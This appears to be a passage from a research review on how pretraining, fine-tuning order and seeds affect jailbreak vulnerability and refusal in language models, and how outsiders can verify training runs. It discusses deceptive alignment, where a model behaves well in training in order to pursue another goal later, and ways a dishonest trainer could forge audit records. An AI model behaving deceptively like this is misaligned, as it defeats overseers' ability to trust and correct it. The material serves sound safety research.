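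| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | If one model fails on a prompt at least 9 times in 10, how often the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed only | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run, same data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues could also identify a model's pretraining run from its profile. They matched each model with one fine-tuning seed to the most similar of the 75 models with the other seed, and found the right pretraining run every time. With 50 random prompts instead of the full set, they found it 98% of the time. The same kind of matching identified the data recipe of an unseen pretraining run in only 24 of 50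 cases.

Models from different pretraining runs of the same recipe rarely gave opposite results on a prompt. Only about 0.2% of prompts had a non-refusal rate of at least 90% in one model and at most 10% in another. Most differences were smaller changes in how often a prompt avoided a refusal.

Some prompts are harder to refuse than others for almost any model, which raises all the correlations. Chang and colleagues corrected for this on 1,212 prompts that combined 91 attack types with 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated the average effect of each attack type and each request, then subtracted both. The remainders correlated at 0.946 between copies of one base model, but only at 0.421 between pretraining runs on the same data and 0.365 between runs on different data.

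### Checking the judge and the model size

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. In a sample of answers from the 150 models, it labeled 55% as non-refusals, while two of the study's authors labeled about 30% that way. This could have inflated the main result, because two copies of one base model often give similar answers, and WildGuard may make the same mistake on both.

The same two authors therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing which model had written them or how WildGuard had labelled them. With their labels, the correlation between copies of one base model was 0.156 higher than the correlation between models from different runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. The human check supports the direction of the result but leaves its size uncertain. One annotator had also registered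 the study's predictions, although the difference was positive with either annotator's labels alone.

The gap between fine-tuning seeds and pretraining runs also appeared in smaller models from one recipe. It was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The gap showed no steady trend across these sizes, which are too small to predict it in much larger models. All the models came from one family with the same basic architecture.

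### Which prompts succeed and how many

Pretraining data mattered more for a model's average failure rate than for which prompts it failed on. Chang and colleagues adjusted the average failure rates for WildGuard's errors, then attributed 49% of the variance across models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the fine-tuning seed.

These results are compatible because a correlation doesn't change when all the rates rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose model A has non-refusal rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four prompts, and model B has rates of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Their correlation is 1, although B's average is ten points higher. Model C has rates of 40%, 20%, 80% and 60%. Its average is the same as A's, but its correlation with A is only 0.6. The effect of changing the data can be more like the difference between A and B, and the effect of a new pretraining run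 more like the difference between A and C.

The published figures also give a rough idea of the differences on single prompts. In one recipe, the rates had a standard deviation across prompts of about 34 points after correction for sampling noise. If two models have this same spread and a correlation of c, the standard deviation of the difference between their rates is

$$34\,\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

The difference on a single prompt is about 6 points between two fine-tuning seeds, 21 between two pretraining runs and 23 between two recipes. Most of these differences cancel in an average over thousands of prompts. The averages have standard deviations of 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds, 2.7 between pretraining runs and 3.5 between recipes.

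The shares of variance in these averages are much less certain than the correlations. The 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and using another judge or set of prompts changes the order of the shares.

| Average non-refusal rate | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, WildGuard, adjusted for its errors | 49% | 32% | 19% |
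| Jailbreak prompts, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

The last row shows the rate of mistaken refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request. This rate depended mostly on the pretraining run, and here the intervals for the data and the run don't overlap. A developer who compares mistaken refusals in two models with different pretraining data could easily attribute a difference to the data when it came from the runs.

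Chang and colleagues traced some of the difference between runs to the models' internal activations. A fine-tuned model tends to have a direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For each prompt, they measured how far a model's activations lay along this direction, then replaced that value with the one from a model from another pretraining run. This raised the correlation between the two runs' profiles, closing about 49% of the gap to the correlation between two copies of one base model. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the profiles less alike. Pretraining runs therefore seem to differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal after safety training.

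### Pretraining again from the same seed

A shared pretraining seed might explain why copies of one base model are so similar. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one base model's pretraining twice with the original seed, data and settings. The initial weights matched exactly. They also trained two partial reruns that each shared either the initial weights or the data order with the original, but not both. They then fine-tuned every base model in the same way with four seeds.

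| What the two base models share | Corrected correlation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Everything (the same base model) | 0.985 |
| Data recipe, initial weights and data order | 0.844 |
| Data recipe and initial weights | 0.822 |
| Data recipe and data order | 0.822 |
| Data recipe only, in the partial-rerun comparison | 0.823 |
| Data recipe only, among the original models | 0.814 |

Sharing the pretraining seed closed only about 18% of the gap between separate pretraining runs and copies of one base model. This gain may be partly chance, because scores for the three pairs of original models ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless requests, models from the same pretraining seed were slightly less alike than models from different seeds.

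The partial reruns showed no detectable gain from sharing either initial weights or data order. They involved only four base models, and some pairs also differed in pretraining hardware, so they could have missed a small effect. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found signs that data order causes somewhat more variation than initial weights in models with 160 million parameters. It measured how much different kinds of training examples contributed to learning, so its result doesn't contradict the one on refusals.

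The same-seed runs differed because of the rounding effects described earlier. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started three runs from identical weights and compared them at every step. After one step, the weights differed by about 0.00025% of their overall size. After 100 steps, they differed by about 2%, nearly 8,000 times as much.

After 2,500 of 69,369 steps, the distance between the first full rerun's weights and the original's was 86% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. By the end, it was 94%. Rounding therefore had almost as much effect on the final weights as choosing a new seed. The difference barely showed in the average loss on held-out text, which stayed close to the original models' in both reruns.

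Others can't recreate the jailbreak profile of a model from an ordinary pretraining run using only the published data, code and seed. They need the saved base model, or reproducible arithmetic throughout, as in OPEN-1B.

### Fine-tuning again from the same seed

Rounding had much less effect during fine-tuning. In one test, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model twice with the same seed. The final weights were 6.4 apart, compared with 34.3 after a change of fine-tuning seed. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between weights.)

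They also retrained 12 fine-tuned models with the same seeds but divided the optimizer's work differently among the GPUs, which changed the order of some additions. The new weights were at a distance of 7.4 to 10.3 from the old ones, with an average of 9.0. But the old and new profiles had a corrected correlation of 0.9999, and the refusal rate on each of the seven prompt sources changed by at most 2.2 points.

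The greater stability of fine-tuning fits the results of Kwok and colleagues, because fine-tuning starts from a trained model, uses lower learning rates and takes fewer steps. A developer who keeps the base model and repeats the safety training with the same seed should get nearly the same pattern of refusals, even without bitwise reproducibility. This evidence covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but not reinforcement learning.

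The results also help fill a gap left by the data-order experiments that measured loss instead of refusals. The fine-tuning seed changed only the order of the examples, so the standard deviation of 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds is nearly a direct measurement of how much the non-refusal rate varies with example order. It includes a little hardware noise and uses WildGuard's unadjusted labels.

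Chang and colleagues found larger changes on some benchmarks when they ran DPO on OLMo 2 1B with three data orders, starting each time from the same supervised fine-tuned model. The refusal rate differed by up to 7.6 points on OR-Bench, a test of mistaken refusals, and by up to 6.3 points on WildJailbreak. When they repeated DPO with the same order, the refusal rate changed by no more than 1.6 points on any source of prompts. The refusal profiles from different orders still correlated at 0.981 to 0.989, so reshuffling mostly raised or lowered refusals across many prompts together.

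### Comparing attacks and data with one model

Among pairs of models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, 67% were most vulnerable to the same attack type. The other 33% differed because of the seed and the small number of prompts and answers for each attack type. Among pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data, 27% were most vulnerable to the same attack type.

Clear differences between attack types could also reverse. When one type's success rate was 10 to 20 points higher than another's on one model, the order reversed on a model from a different pretraining run 25.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after a change of fine-tuning seed. Even leads above 20 points reversed between pretraining runs 8.9% of the time. A developer who has tested one model can therefore expect the ranking to hold fairly well after the same safety training with a new seed, but should retest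 after a new pretraining run.

Comparisons of pretraining data have a similar problem. Chang and colleagues had six models for each pretraining recipe. They ranked pairs of recipes by the average failure rate of one model from each, then checked the order against the averages over all six models. The two orders differed in 23.4% of comparisons, and in 14.8% when the recipes' six-model averages were at least two points apart. These are only approximate error rates, because the six-model averages are estimates and include the models being compared.

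Extra fine-tuning seeds can't remove the variation between pretraining runs. Let B be the number of base models per recipe and P the number of fine-tuning seeds for each. With standard deviations of 2.7 points between runs and 2.1 between fine-tuning seeds, the standard error of a recipe's average is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.7^2}{B}+\frac{2.1^2}{BP}}$$

One base model with one fine-tuning seed gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Four fine-tuning seeds on the same base model reduce it to 2.9, while two base models with one seed each reduce it to 2.4. Three base models bring it to about 2 points, and reaching 1 point would take about 12. But each new base model took about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain, compared with about 30 for fine-tuning. That difference makes it tempting to vary only the fine-tuning seed, even when a claim about pretraining data needs more base models.

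### Changing the safety data

The main comparison kept the safety data fixed. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced all the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number of examples from other public datasets. They left the non-safety examples and the DPO stage unchanged.

When both models used the new safety data, the pretraining run mattered about as much as before. Copies of one base model correlated at 0.966, and models from different runs at 0.788. But when one model used the old data and the other the new, copies of one base model correlated at 0.558, far below the correlation of about 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs with the same safety data. The new data also cut the average non-refusal rate, as measured by WildGuard, from 49% to 25%.

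The pretraining run strongly affects how a model responds to given safety training, but changing that training can have a larger effect, so pretraining alone doesn't determine a model's weaknesses. The effect of changing the safety data also depended on the prompts. Two models trained from the same base model on different safety data correlated at 0.390 on WildJailbreak prompts and at 0.821 on HarmBench prompts. The old safety data included WildJailbreak training examples, which may explain why replacing it had such a large effect on WildJailbreak prompts.

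The pretraining run still had some influence when the safety data differed. Models fine-tuned on different safety data correlated at 0.558 when they came from the same run and 0.470 when they came from different runs. This test used only three base models from one recipe and one alternative set of safety data.

### The last data before fine-tuning

A pretraining run can also affect how much safety training survives later updates. *Similar Models Learn Differently* took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B after 49 billion tokens and trained six branches from it, each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests and criticised unsafe answers. All six branches then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, followed by DPO on preference pairs that were not chosen for safety.

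After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO reduced these rates to about 57% and 64%. The safety branch's rate started slightly lower but fell less. The same pattern appeared with other kinds of later training and in a second model family.

| Later training | Refusals lost by the web branch | Refusals lost by the safety branch |
|---|---|---|
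| DPO on general preferences | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |
| DPO on general preferences, Pythia-1B | 25.3 points | 10.5 points |

The two branches learned the mathematical tasks equally well, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by learning less. In a one-seed check, DPO also moved the weights of both branches by almost the same amount. This resembles the earlier case of models that behave alike but respond differently to training, except that these models had similar test scores rather than identical functions.

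The timing of the safety text mattered too. Two more branches trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal on three benchmarks by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text came last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first.

The reported spreads come from three seeds for fine-tuning and evaluation. Each main branch had only one run of the final 500 million tokens, so the spreads don't include chance variation from that stage. A separate run with a single pass through the safety text gave similar results, and so did the test on Pythia, so chance is a less likely explanation.

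These findings are consistent with those of Chang and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. In the 150 models, pretraining data had little effect on which jailbreaks worked, but it did affect the models' average failure rates. The branching experiment measured average refusals before and after further training.

The safety branch also refused more harmless requests in the OLMo tests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety branch's advantage shrank when the same 500 million tokens came later in pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. At 4 trillion tokens, a final stage of the same relative size as in the first experiment would need about 40 billion tokens, and the study didn't test one that long.

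## Do earlier training stages still matter after safety training?

Developers fine-tune a model in several stages, and customers often add more. In experiments, later training can quickly cancel an earlier stage's effect on how often the model refuses. But the order of the stages still affects the final refusal rate, and an earlier stage can change how fast the model later gains or loses safe behaviour. An auditor who examines only the last stage could therefore miss effects of earlier ones.

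### High and low path dependence

Alignment theorists care about this question because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because that helps it pursue some other goal later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger points out that such a model acts just like an honest one throughout training. Since the training data fits both equally well, the outcome depends on which kind of model training tends to produce.

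Hubinger borrows an example from Ajeya Cotra in which a classifier learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour or by shape works equally well, so only swapping the colours reveals which rule the classifier learned. Networks consistently learn to sort by colour.

Two broad accounts describe how training settles such cases. Under high path dependence, what a model learns early shapes what it learns later, so different runs can produce very different models. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happens along the way.

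| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Can an early intervention steer the final model? | Yes, its effects tend to last | Rarely, because later training replaces them |
| Does a test halfway through training predict the final model? | Usually | Not reliably |
| Do developers with similar recipes get similar models? | Not reliably | Yes |
| Can one predict the final model without its history? | No, one has to follow the steps in order | Yes, by asking which solution that fits the data is simplest |

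If path dependence is high, a developer could train a model to be honest early and expect the honesty to last, but another developer using a slightly different training process might get a deceptive model. If it is low, early honesty training would offer little protection, but one developer's result would be a good predictor of what other developers get.

As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that sometimes generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, where networks eventually reach an exact algorithm for arithmetic, and a study in which gradient descent found particular solutions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data did. The weight-combining experiments described earlier weaken the grokking example, because their networks solved the same arithmetic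 with different internal circuits.

Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought high path dependence was also possible, with a continuum between the two. He also noted that a model's early behaviour and the results of similar runs might both predict the final model. The table's rows can therefore give different answers about path dependence, as they do in safety fine-tuning.

### The argument from connected models

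A forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argues that fine-tuning the largest models is path dependent. It relies on linear mode connectivity. Two models are connected in this sense if the loss doesn't rise anywhere along the straight line between their weights, so the loss barrier defined earlier is zero. The argument has four steps:

1. Connected copies of a model generalize in similar ways, according to experiments on image models and BERT.
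2. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, while copies of RoBERTa and T5, which had much longer pretraining, are usually connected.
3. The largest language models read their pretraining data only once, so their pretraining stops well before the loss levels off, as BERT's did.
4. Fine-tuning them with different seeds should therefore produce disconnected models that generalize differently.

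The post also cites a team that trained reward models for summarization with 3 to 10 seeds and got better results by keeping the best one.

The first step works in only one direction, because disconnected copies can also generalize alike, even if connected copies always do. For example, two networks that differ only in the order of their units compute the same function, yet the loss can rise sharply along the line between their weights.

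The second step compares a few models that differ in more than pretraining length, and later evidence partly contradicts it. Kwok and colleagues found larger barriers after longer pretraining in OLMo-1B and, on two tasks, in MultiBERT. The third step treats the number of passes through the data as a measure of convergence, but a small model trained once on trillions of tokens may be close to a plateau. The post suggests that fine-tuning LLaMA, a smaller model trained for longer, may give more consistent results than fine-tuning GPT-3. The post was written in about two hours and presents its conclusion as untested.

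The evidence on refusals goes against the prediction in the fourth step. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned base models that had been trained on 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of what OLMo 2 1B eventually received. By the post's reasoning, this fine-tuning should have been path dependent, but copies fine-tuned with different data orders failed on nearly the same jailbreak prompts. This is good evidence that path dependence within a stage is low, at least for refusals.

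### The same tasks in six orders

Changing the order of whole stages has a much larger effect. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with LoRA on three harmless tasks in turn. The tasks were completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. The table gives the share of 240 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, according to an automated judge.

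| Order of the tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |

Every training order made both models less safe. The standard deviation across orders was 7.4 points for Mistral and 12.2 for Llama, although all six versions of each model had trained on the same examples. When the researchers repeated one order with three seeds, the standard deviation was only 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. Across all the training methods they tried, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points.

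Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and the choice of seed might matter more in the other orders. With a second seed, Mistral was again most harmful on average when science came last and least harmful when code came last, but the gap between those averages fell from 12.9 points to 7.9.

These results fit neither account completely. Runs with the same training order agreed closely, as low path dependence predicts, but the final model still depended on its training history. Recent training seemed to matter most. The later the science questions came, the more harmful both models were on average. Llama's rate rose from 24% when those questions came first to 48% when they came last.

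The order of the earlier tasks also mattered, since orders that ended with the same task still differed by 1.6 to 11.3 points. The effect of the science questions depended on what came before them. In Llama, they raised the harmful rate by 4.6 points as the first task and by 12.9 or 21.7 points as the last. In Mistral, they raised it more as the first task (13.3 points) than as the last (3.7 or 8.4 points). A developer therefore can't measure each stage's effect separately and add up the results.

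The researchers then mixed the same 500 safety examples into every stage, a method known as experience replay. The examples paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. The researchers tried training the model on these responses, training it to match the original model's raw outputs on the same examples, and doing both. The table gives averages over three of the orders.

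| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: mistaken refusals | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

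With both signals, the standard deviation of the harmful-answer rate across all six orders fell to 1.2 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Llama. Rates near zero have little room to vary, which explains part of this drop. But matching the original outputs left Mistral's rate near 47% and still cut the standard deviation across three orders from 10.1 to 3.8 points. Repeating safety data in every stage therefore seems to make harmful compliance less dependent on order.

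The rate of mistaken refusals showed no such benefit. Its standard deviation across the six orders rose from 1.6 to 4.5 points in Mistral and from 3.4 to 4.0 in Llama. The benchmark consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the rates overstate how often the models would refuse ordinary requests.

Models with similar refusal rates can also differ internally. Llama gave harmful responses at almost the same rate after training on safe answers alone as after training on both signals. The researchers then removed the direction in each model's activations that best separated harmful from harmless requests. This eliminated 6% of refusals in the first model and 54% in the second. The test used 60 prompts and one layer. The two models also had different training objectives, so the result doesn't show that training order alone can produce such a difference.

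### Safety first or helpfulness first

Training a model to be helpful after safety training might undo the safety training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested safety and helpfulness training in both orders on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were agents that used simulated tools to carry out requests that were mostly legitimate but risky. In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's medication without giving the amount. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount.

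Plaut used DPO with LoRA and measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training. If S is the safety score of a model trained only on safety, H that of a model trained only on helpfulness, and SH that of a model trained on safety and then helpfulness, then

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{SH-H}{S-H}$$

A value of 0 means the second stage erased the difference, and a value of 1 means it had no effect. The average was 0.84, and results for individual models and settings ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, the corresponding value for helpfulness was only 0.04 to 0.11, so it erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

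Both orders produced a model close to one trained on safety alone, so the kind of training mattered more than the order. The similarity between the two orders is evidence of low path dependence in one respect, but the results also show that the effects of early safety training can last through a later stage. Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

Refusals in ordinary chat seem more fragile. General preference training removed many refusals in the branching experiment described earlier. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites a two-stage study in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Asking before a risky action and refusing a harmful request are different behaviours, and one may last longer than the other.

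### Why alignment can reverse

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of how alignment changes from step to step in supervised fine-tuning. Let s be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal of a harmful request. Let aᵢ be the probability of each particular answer given that the answer is aligned, bᵢ the same for unaligned answers, and pᵢ the share of each answer in the training data. In the simplest case, with one-token answers and no spillover between them, a small step with learning rate η changes s by about

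$$\Delta s=\eta\,s(1-s)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force is the effect of the training data, and it is positive when the data resembles the model's own aligned answers more than its unaligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's current probabilities. It generally lowers s when the model is strongly aligned and raises it when the model is strongly misaligned.

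The rebound is stronger when the model's answers are less varied. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of two harmful answers with equal probability. If it always refuses with the same sentence, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85. If it alternates equally between two sentences, the force is −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40. New data that favours neither kind of answer would therefore weaken refusals about twice as fast in the first case.

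Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. The safety rate quickly returned to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage lasted. The same happened in reverse when they trained models on bad advice and then on good advice.

Huang and colleagues also varied the safe answers, from one fixed refusal sentence to answers in ten different styles. Models trained on less varied answers lost safety faster, starting from the same safety rate, even when the second stage used only harmless instructions. This fits the theory, though they didn't measure the two forces directly because that would be intractable in a large model.

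These results suggest that the safety rate has low path dependence, because a long first stage protected it only slightly better than a short one. They also give developers a reason to use varied refusals in safety training.

### A trace of earlier training

Huang and colleagues then added a third stage that repeated the kind of training used in the first. To compare the models fairly, they started this stage from second-stage checkpoints whose safety rates had returned to within half a percentage point of the original. Models with a longer first stage regained safe behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues call this effect rehearsal priming.

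The formula shows how two models can refuse equally often but learn at different speeds. Suppose each model gives one of two refusals half the time and one of two harmful answers the other half. The first model gives all four responses equally often. The second, because of earlier training, chooses refusal A 90% of the time when it refuses. Both then train on data that contains only refusal A.

| | First model | Second model |
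|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of refusals that use A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Driving force | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rebound force | 0 | −0.16 |
| Increase in refusal from one step | 0.125η | 0.185η |

The second model's refusal rate rises almost 50% faster. A benchmark that counts refusals would give the two models the same score, but their output probabilities differ. The trace of earlier training is therefore visible in the function each network computes, unlike the hidden differences between rescaled models.

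Huang and colleagues looked for such a trace in Gemma-2-2B by measuring the log-probability that the matched checkpoints assigned to each token of the first-stage data. The table shows averages over their three seeds. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Length of the first stage | Safe answers | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −1.380 | −2.326 |
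| 128 steps | −1.148 | −2.164 |
| 256 steps | −1.106 | −2.188 |
| 512 steps | −1.072 | −2.100 |
| 1,024 steps | −1.044 | −2.143 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal, the model gave the safe answers about 40% more probability per token (geometric average) than the base model did. Some of this increase may come from the second stage, which used similar requests and which the base model never went through. Comparing different lengths of the first stage avoids most of that problem. The remaining effect grew with every increase in length for safe answers, but the pattern was noisier for bad advice.

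Relearning speed thus supports high path dependence in the same models whose safety rates supported low path dependence. Faster relearning can also reduce safety. Models that had learned to give bad advice, and then returned to their original misalignment rate, became misaligned again faster when trained on more bad advice. Their misalignment rates were matched less closely than the safety rates, to within three percentage points on 44 prompts.

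The third stage used the same kind of data as the first, so part of the speed-up may come from memorized wording. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, with learning rates at most a thirtieth of the OLMo 2 recipe's. The theory assumes that training on one example keeps affecting answers to others in roughly the same way, which may not hold in longer or more aggressive training. An auditor with the original training data and access to output probabilities could look for a trace of earlier training, but a refusal benchmark alone would not detect it.

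### Honest models and early interventions

Training for other abilities can leave similar differences. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared models trained to the same accuracy by supervised fine-tuning or by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student on the student's own answers. The two kinds responded very differently to later reinforcement learning. In another test, reinforcement learning made a student much stronger but caused later distillation to damage it.

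The effects of some early interventions also survive safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining included positive text about AI stayed more aligned than ordinary models after identical fine-tuning, which included about 150,000 supervised safety examples. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, late safety text had a benefit that shrank when web text followed it. This benefit probably didn't come from copying refusal phrases, because text about norms for AI contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

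A developer therefore can't assume that early honesty training will last, or that later training will erase an early fault. The evidence on refusals is also a poor guide to deceptive alignment. Safety training directly rewards refusing, so it pushes models toward similar refusal rates regardless of their earlier training. It doesn't push them toward similar motives if those motives never affect behaviour during training. Relearning speed may be a better comparison, because the earlier stages didn't reward it either, and it depended on the model's history.

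Researchers could test this more directly by training copies of a model through the same stages in different orders, then comparing them in situations that none of the stages covered. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares five training sequences, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse, because researchers can't use a single sequence to separate a stage's own effect from what the model inherited from earlier training.

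## Can an outsider check that the claimed safety training took place?

An outsider can't tell from a model's refusal rate which training produced it. A regulator who doubts a developer's account, or a customer who paid another company to fine-tune a model, needs evidence about the run itself. Several methods can now show that a provider carried out the recorded calculations on models with billions of weights, usually for a sample of the steps. The tests of these methods used pretraining text or general instructions, so nobody has yet audited a full safety training run this way.

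The final weights are weak evidence of the claimed training because they don't record the steps that produced them. A provider could skip updates, shrink the batches or change the learning rate and still deliver a model that refuses most test prompts. A loss curve is also weak evidence because the provider could make up the numbers.

An auditor could instead repeat part of the run and compare the results, but the saved weights aren't enough to do this. As the AdamW example showed, the next step also depends on the moments and the step counter. An auditor who guessed these would probably get a different next checkpoint even if the provider was honest. The auditor would also need the data position to find the next examples and the random-number state to repeat dropout.

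LoRA makes it practical to save the complete training state, because the optimizer keeps moments only for the small added matrices. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) saved it for a LoRA run on a model with 7 billion weights, in a file of about 61 MB.

### Comparing weights within a tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep a record of their runs. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the list of examples used and a hash of the data. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes.) A verifier loads the weights W from step t, repeats the next k steps and gets new weights W′. The verifier accepts the interval if the distance d between the repeated and recorded weights is below a tolerance δ:

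$$d(W_{t+k},\,W'_{t+k})<\delta$$

The verifier can save work by checking only the largest updates. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

The tolerance was needed because the verifier's hardware rounds differently from the trainer's. It has to be larger than the rounding noise but much smaller than the distance between runs that really differ. For Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, it would have to be between 6.4 (same seed) and 34.3 (new data order). A dishonest trainer could hide any change smaller than the tolerance.

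Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the original proof-of-learning researchers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that forging a training record can take far less computation than training. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists robust and scalable proof-of-learning as unsolved.

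### Recording the rounding decisions

The auditor would need no tolerance if its results matched the trainer's to the last bit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer and auditor both compute each layer in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between GPUs.

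A few differences remain after rounding because two nearly equal numbers can lie on opposite sides of a rounding point. If both parties round to two decimal places, and the trainer's GPU gets 0.71499 while the auditor's gets 0.71501, the first rounds to 0.71 and the second would round to 0.72. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor follows that record and also rounds down to 0.71.

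The auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 0.71001 and the auditor gets 0.70999, both round to 0.71, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 0.70. The trainer therefore records a direction only when a value is close enough to the halfway point, and otherwise records that the auditor should round as usual.

To compare their runs, both parties hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. If the final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If not, the parties compare hashes further down the tree, halving the range each time. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first one that differs. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

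Srivastava and colleagues had a trainer and an auditor get identical weights in full training runs of an image network and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the weights. The auditor had to correct only about 21 values per step.

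A dishonest trainer could still choose which way to round in near-ties. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer too little freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, but they leave the full range of possible effects to future work. The larger practical drawback is that the auditor has to repeat the entire run.

### Sealing the record and drawing steps at random

Xia and colleagues reduce the auditor's work by replaying only a sample of steps. The provider must not know in advance which steps the auditor will choose, so the order of events matters:

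1. **Commit.** Before training, the client and provider publish hashes of the base model, the settings and the data.
2. **Train.** After every step, the provider adds a record with hashes of the training state before and after the step, a hash of the batch, and the reported loss, learning rate and size of the update. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, which links them in a chain. Every few steps, the provider saves the complete training state.
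3. **Seal.** After the last step, the provider hands over the final hash of the chain. Changing any earlier record would now change that hash.
4. **Draw.** Only then does a random draw decide which steps to check.
5. **Replay.** For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares every result with the records, to the last bit.

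If a checkpoint is saved every five steps, an auditor can check step 34 by loading the state saved after step 30 and repeating steps 31 to 34. To check step 36, the auditor has to repeat steps 31 to 36, because they also need to confirm the loss from step 35.

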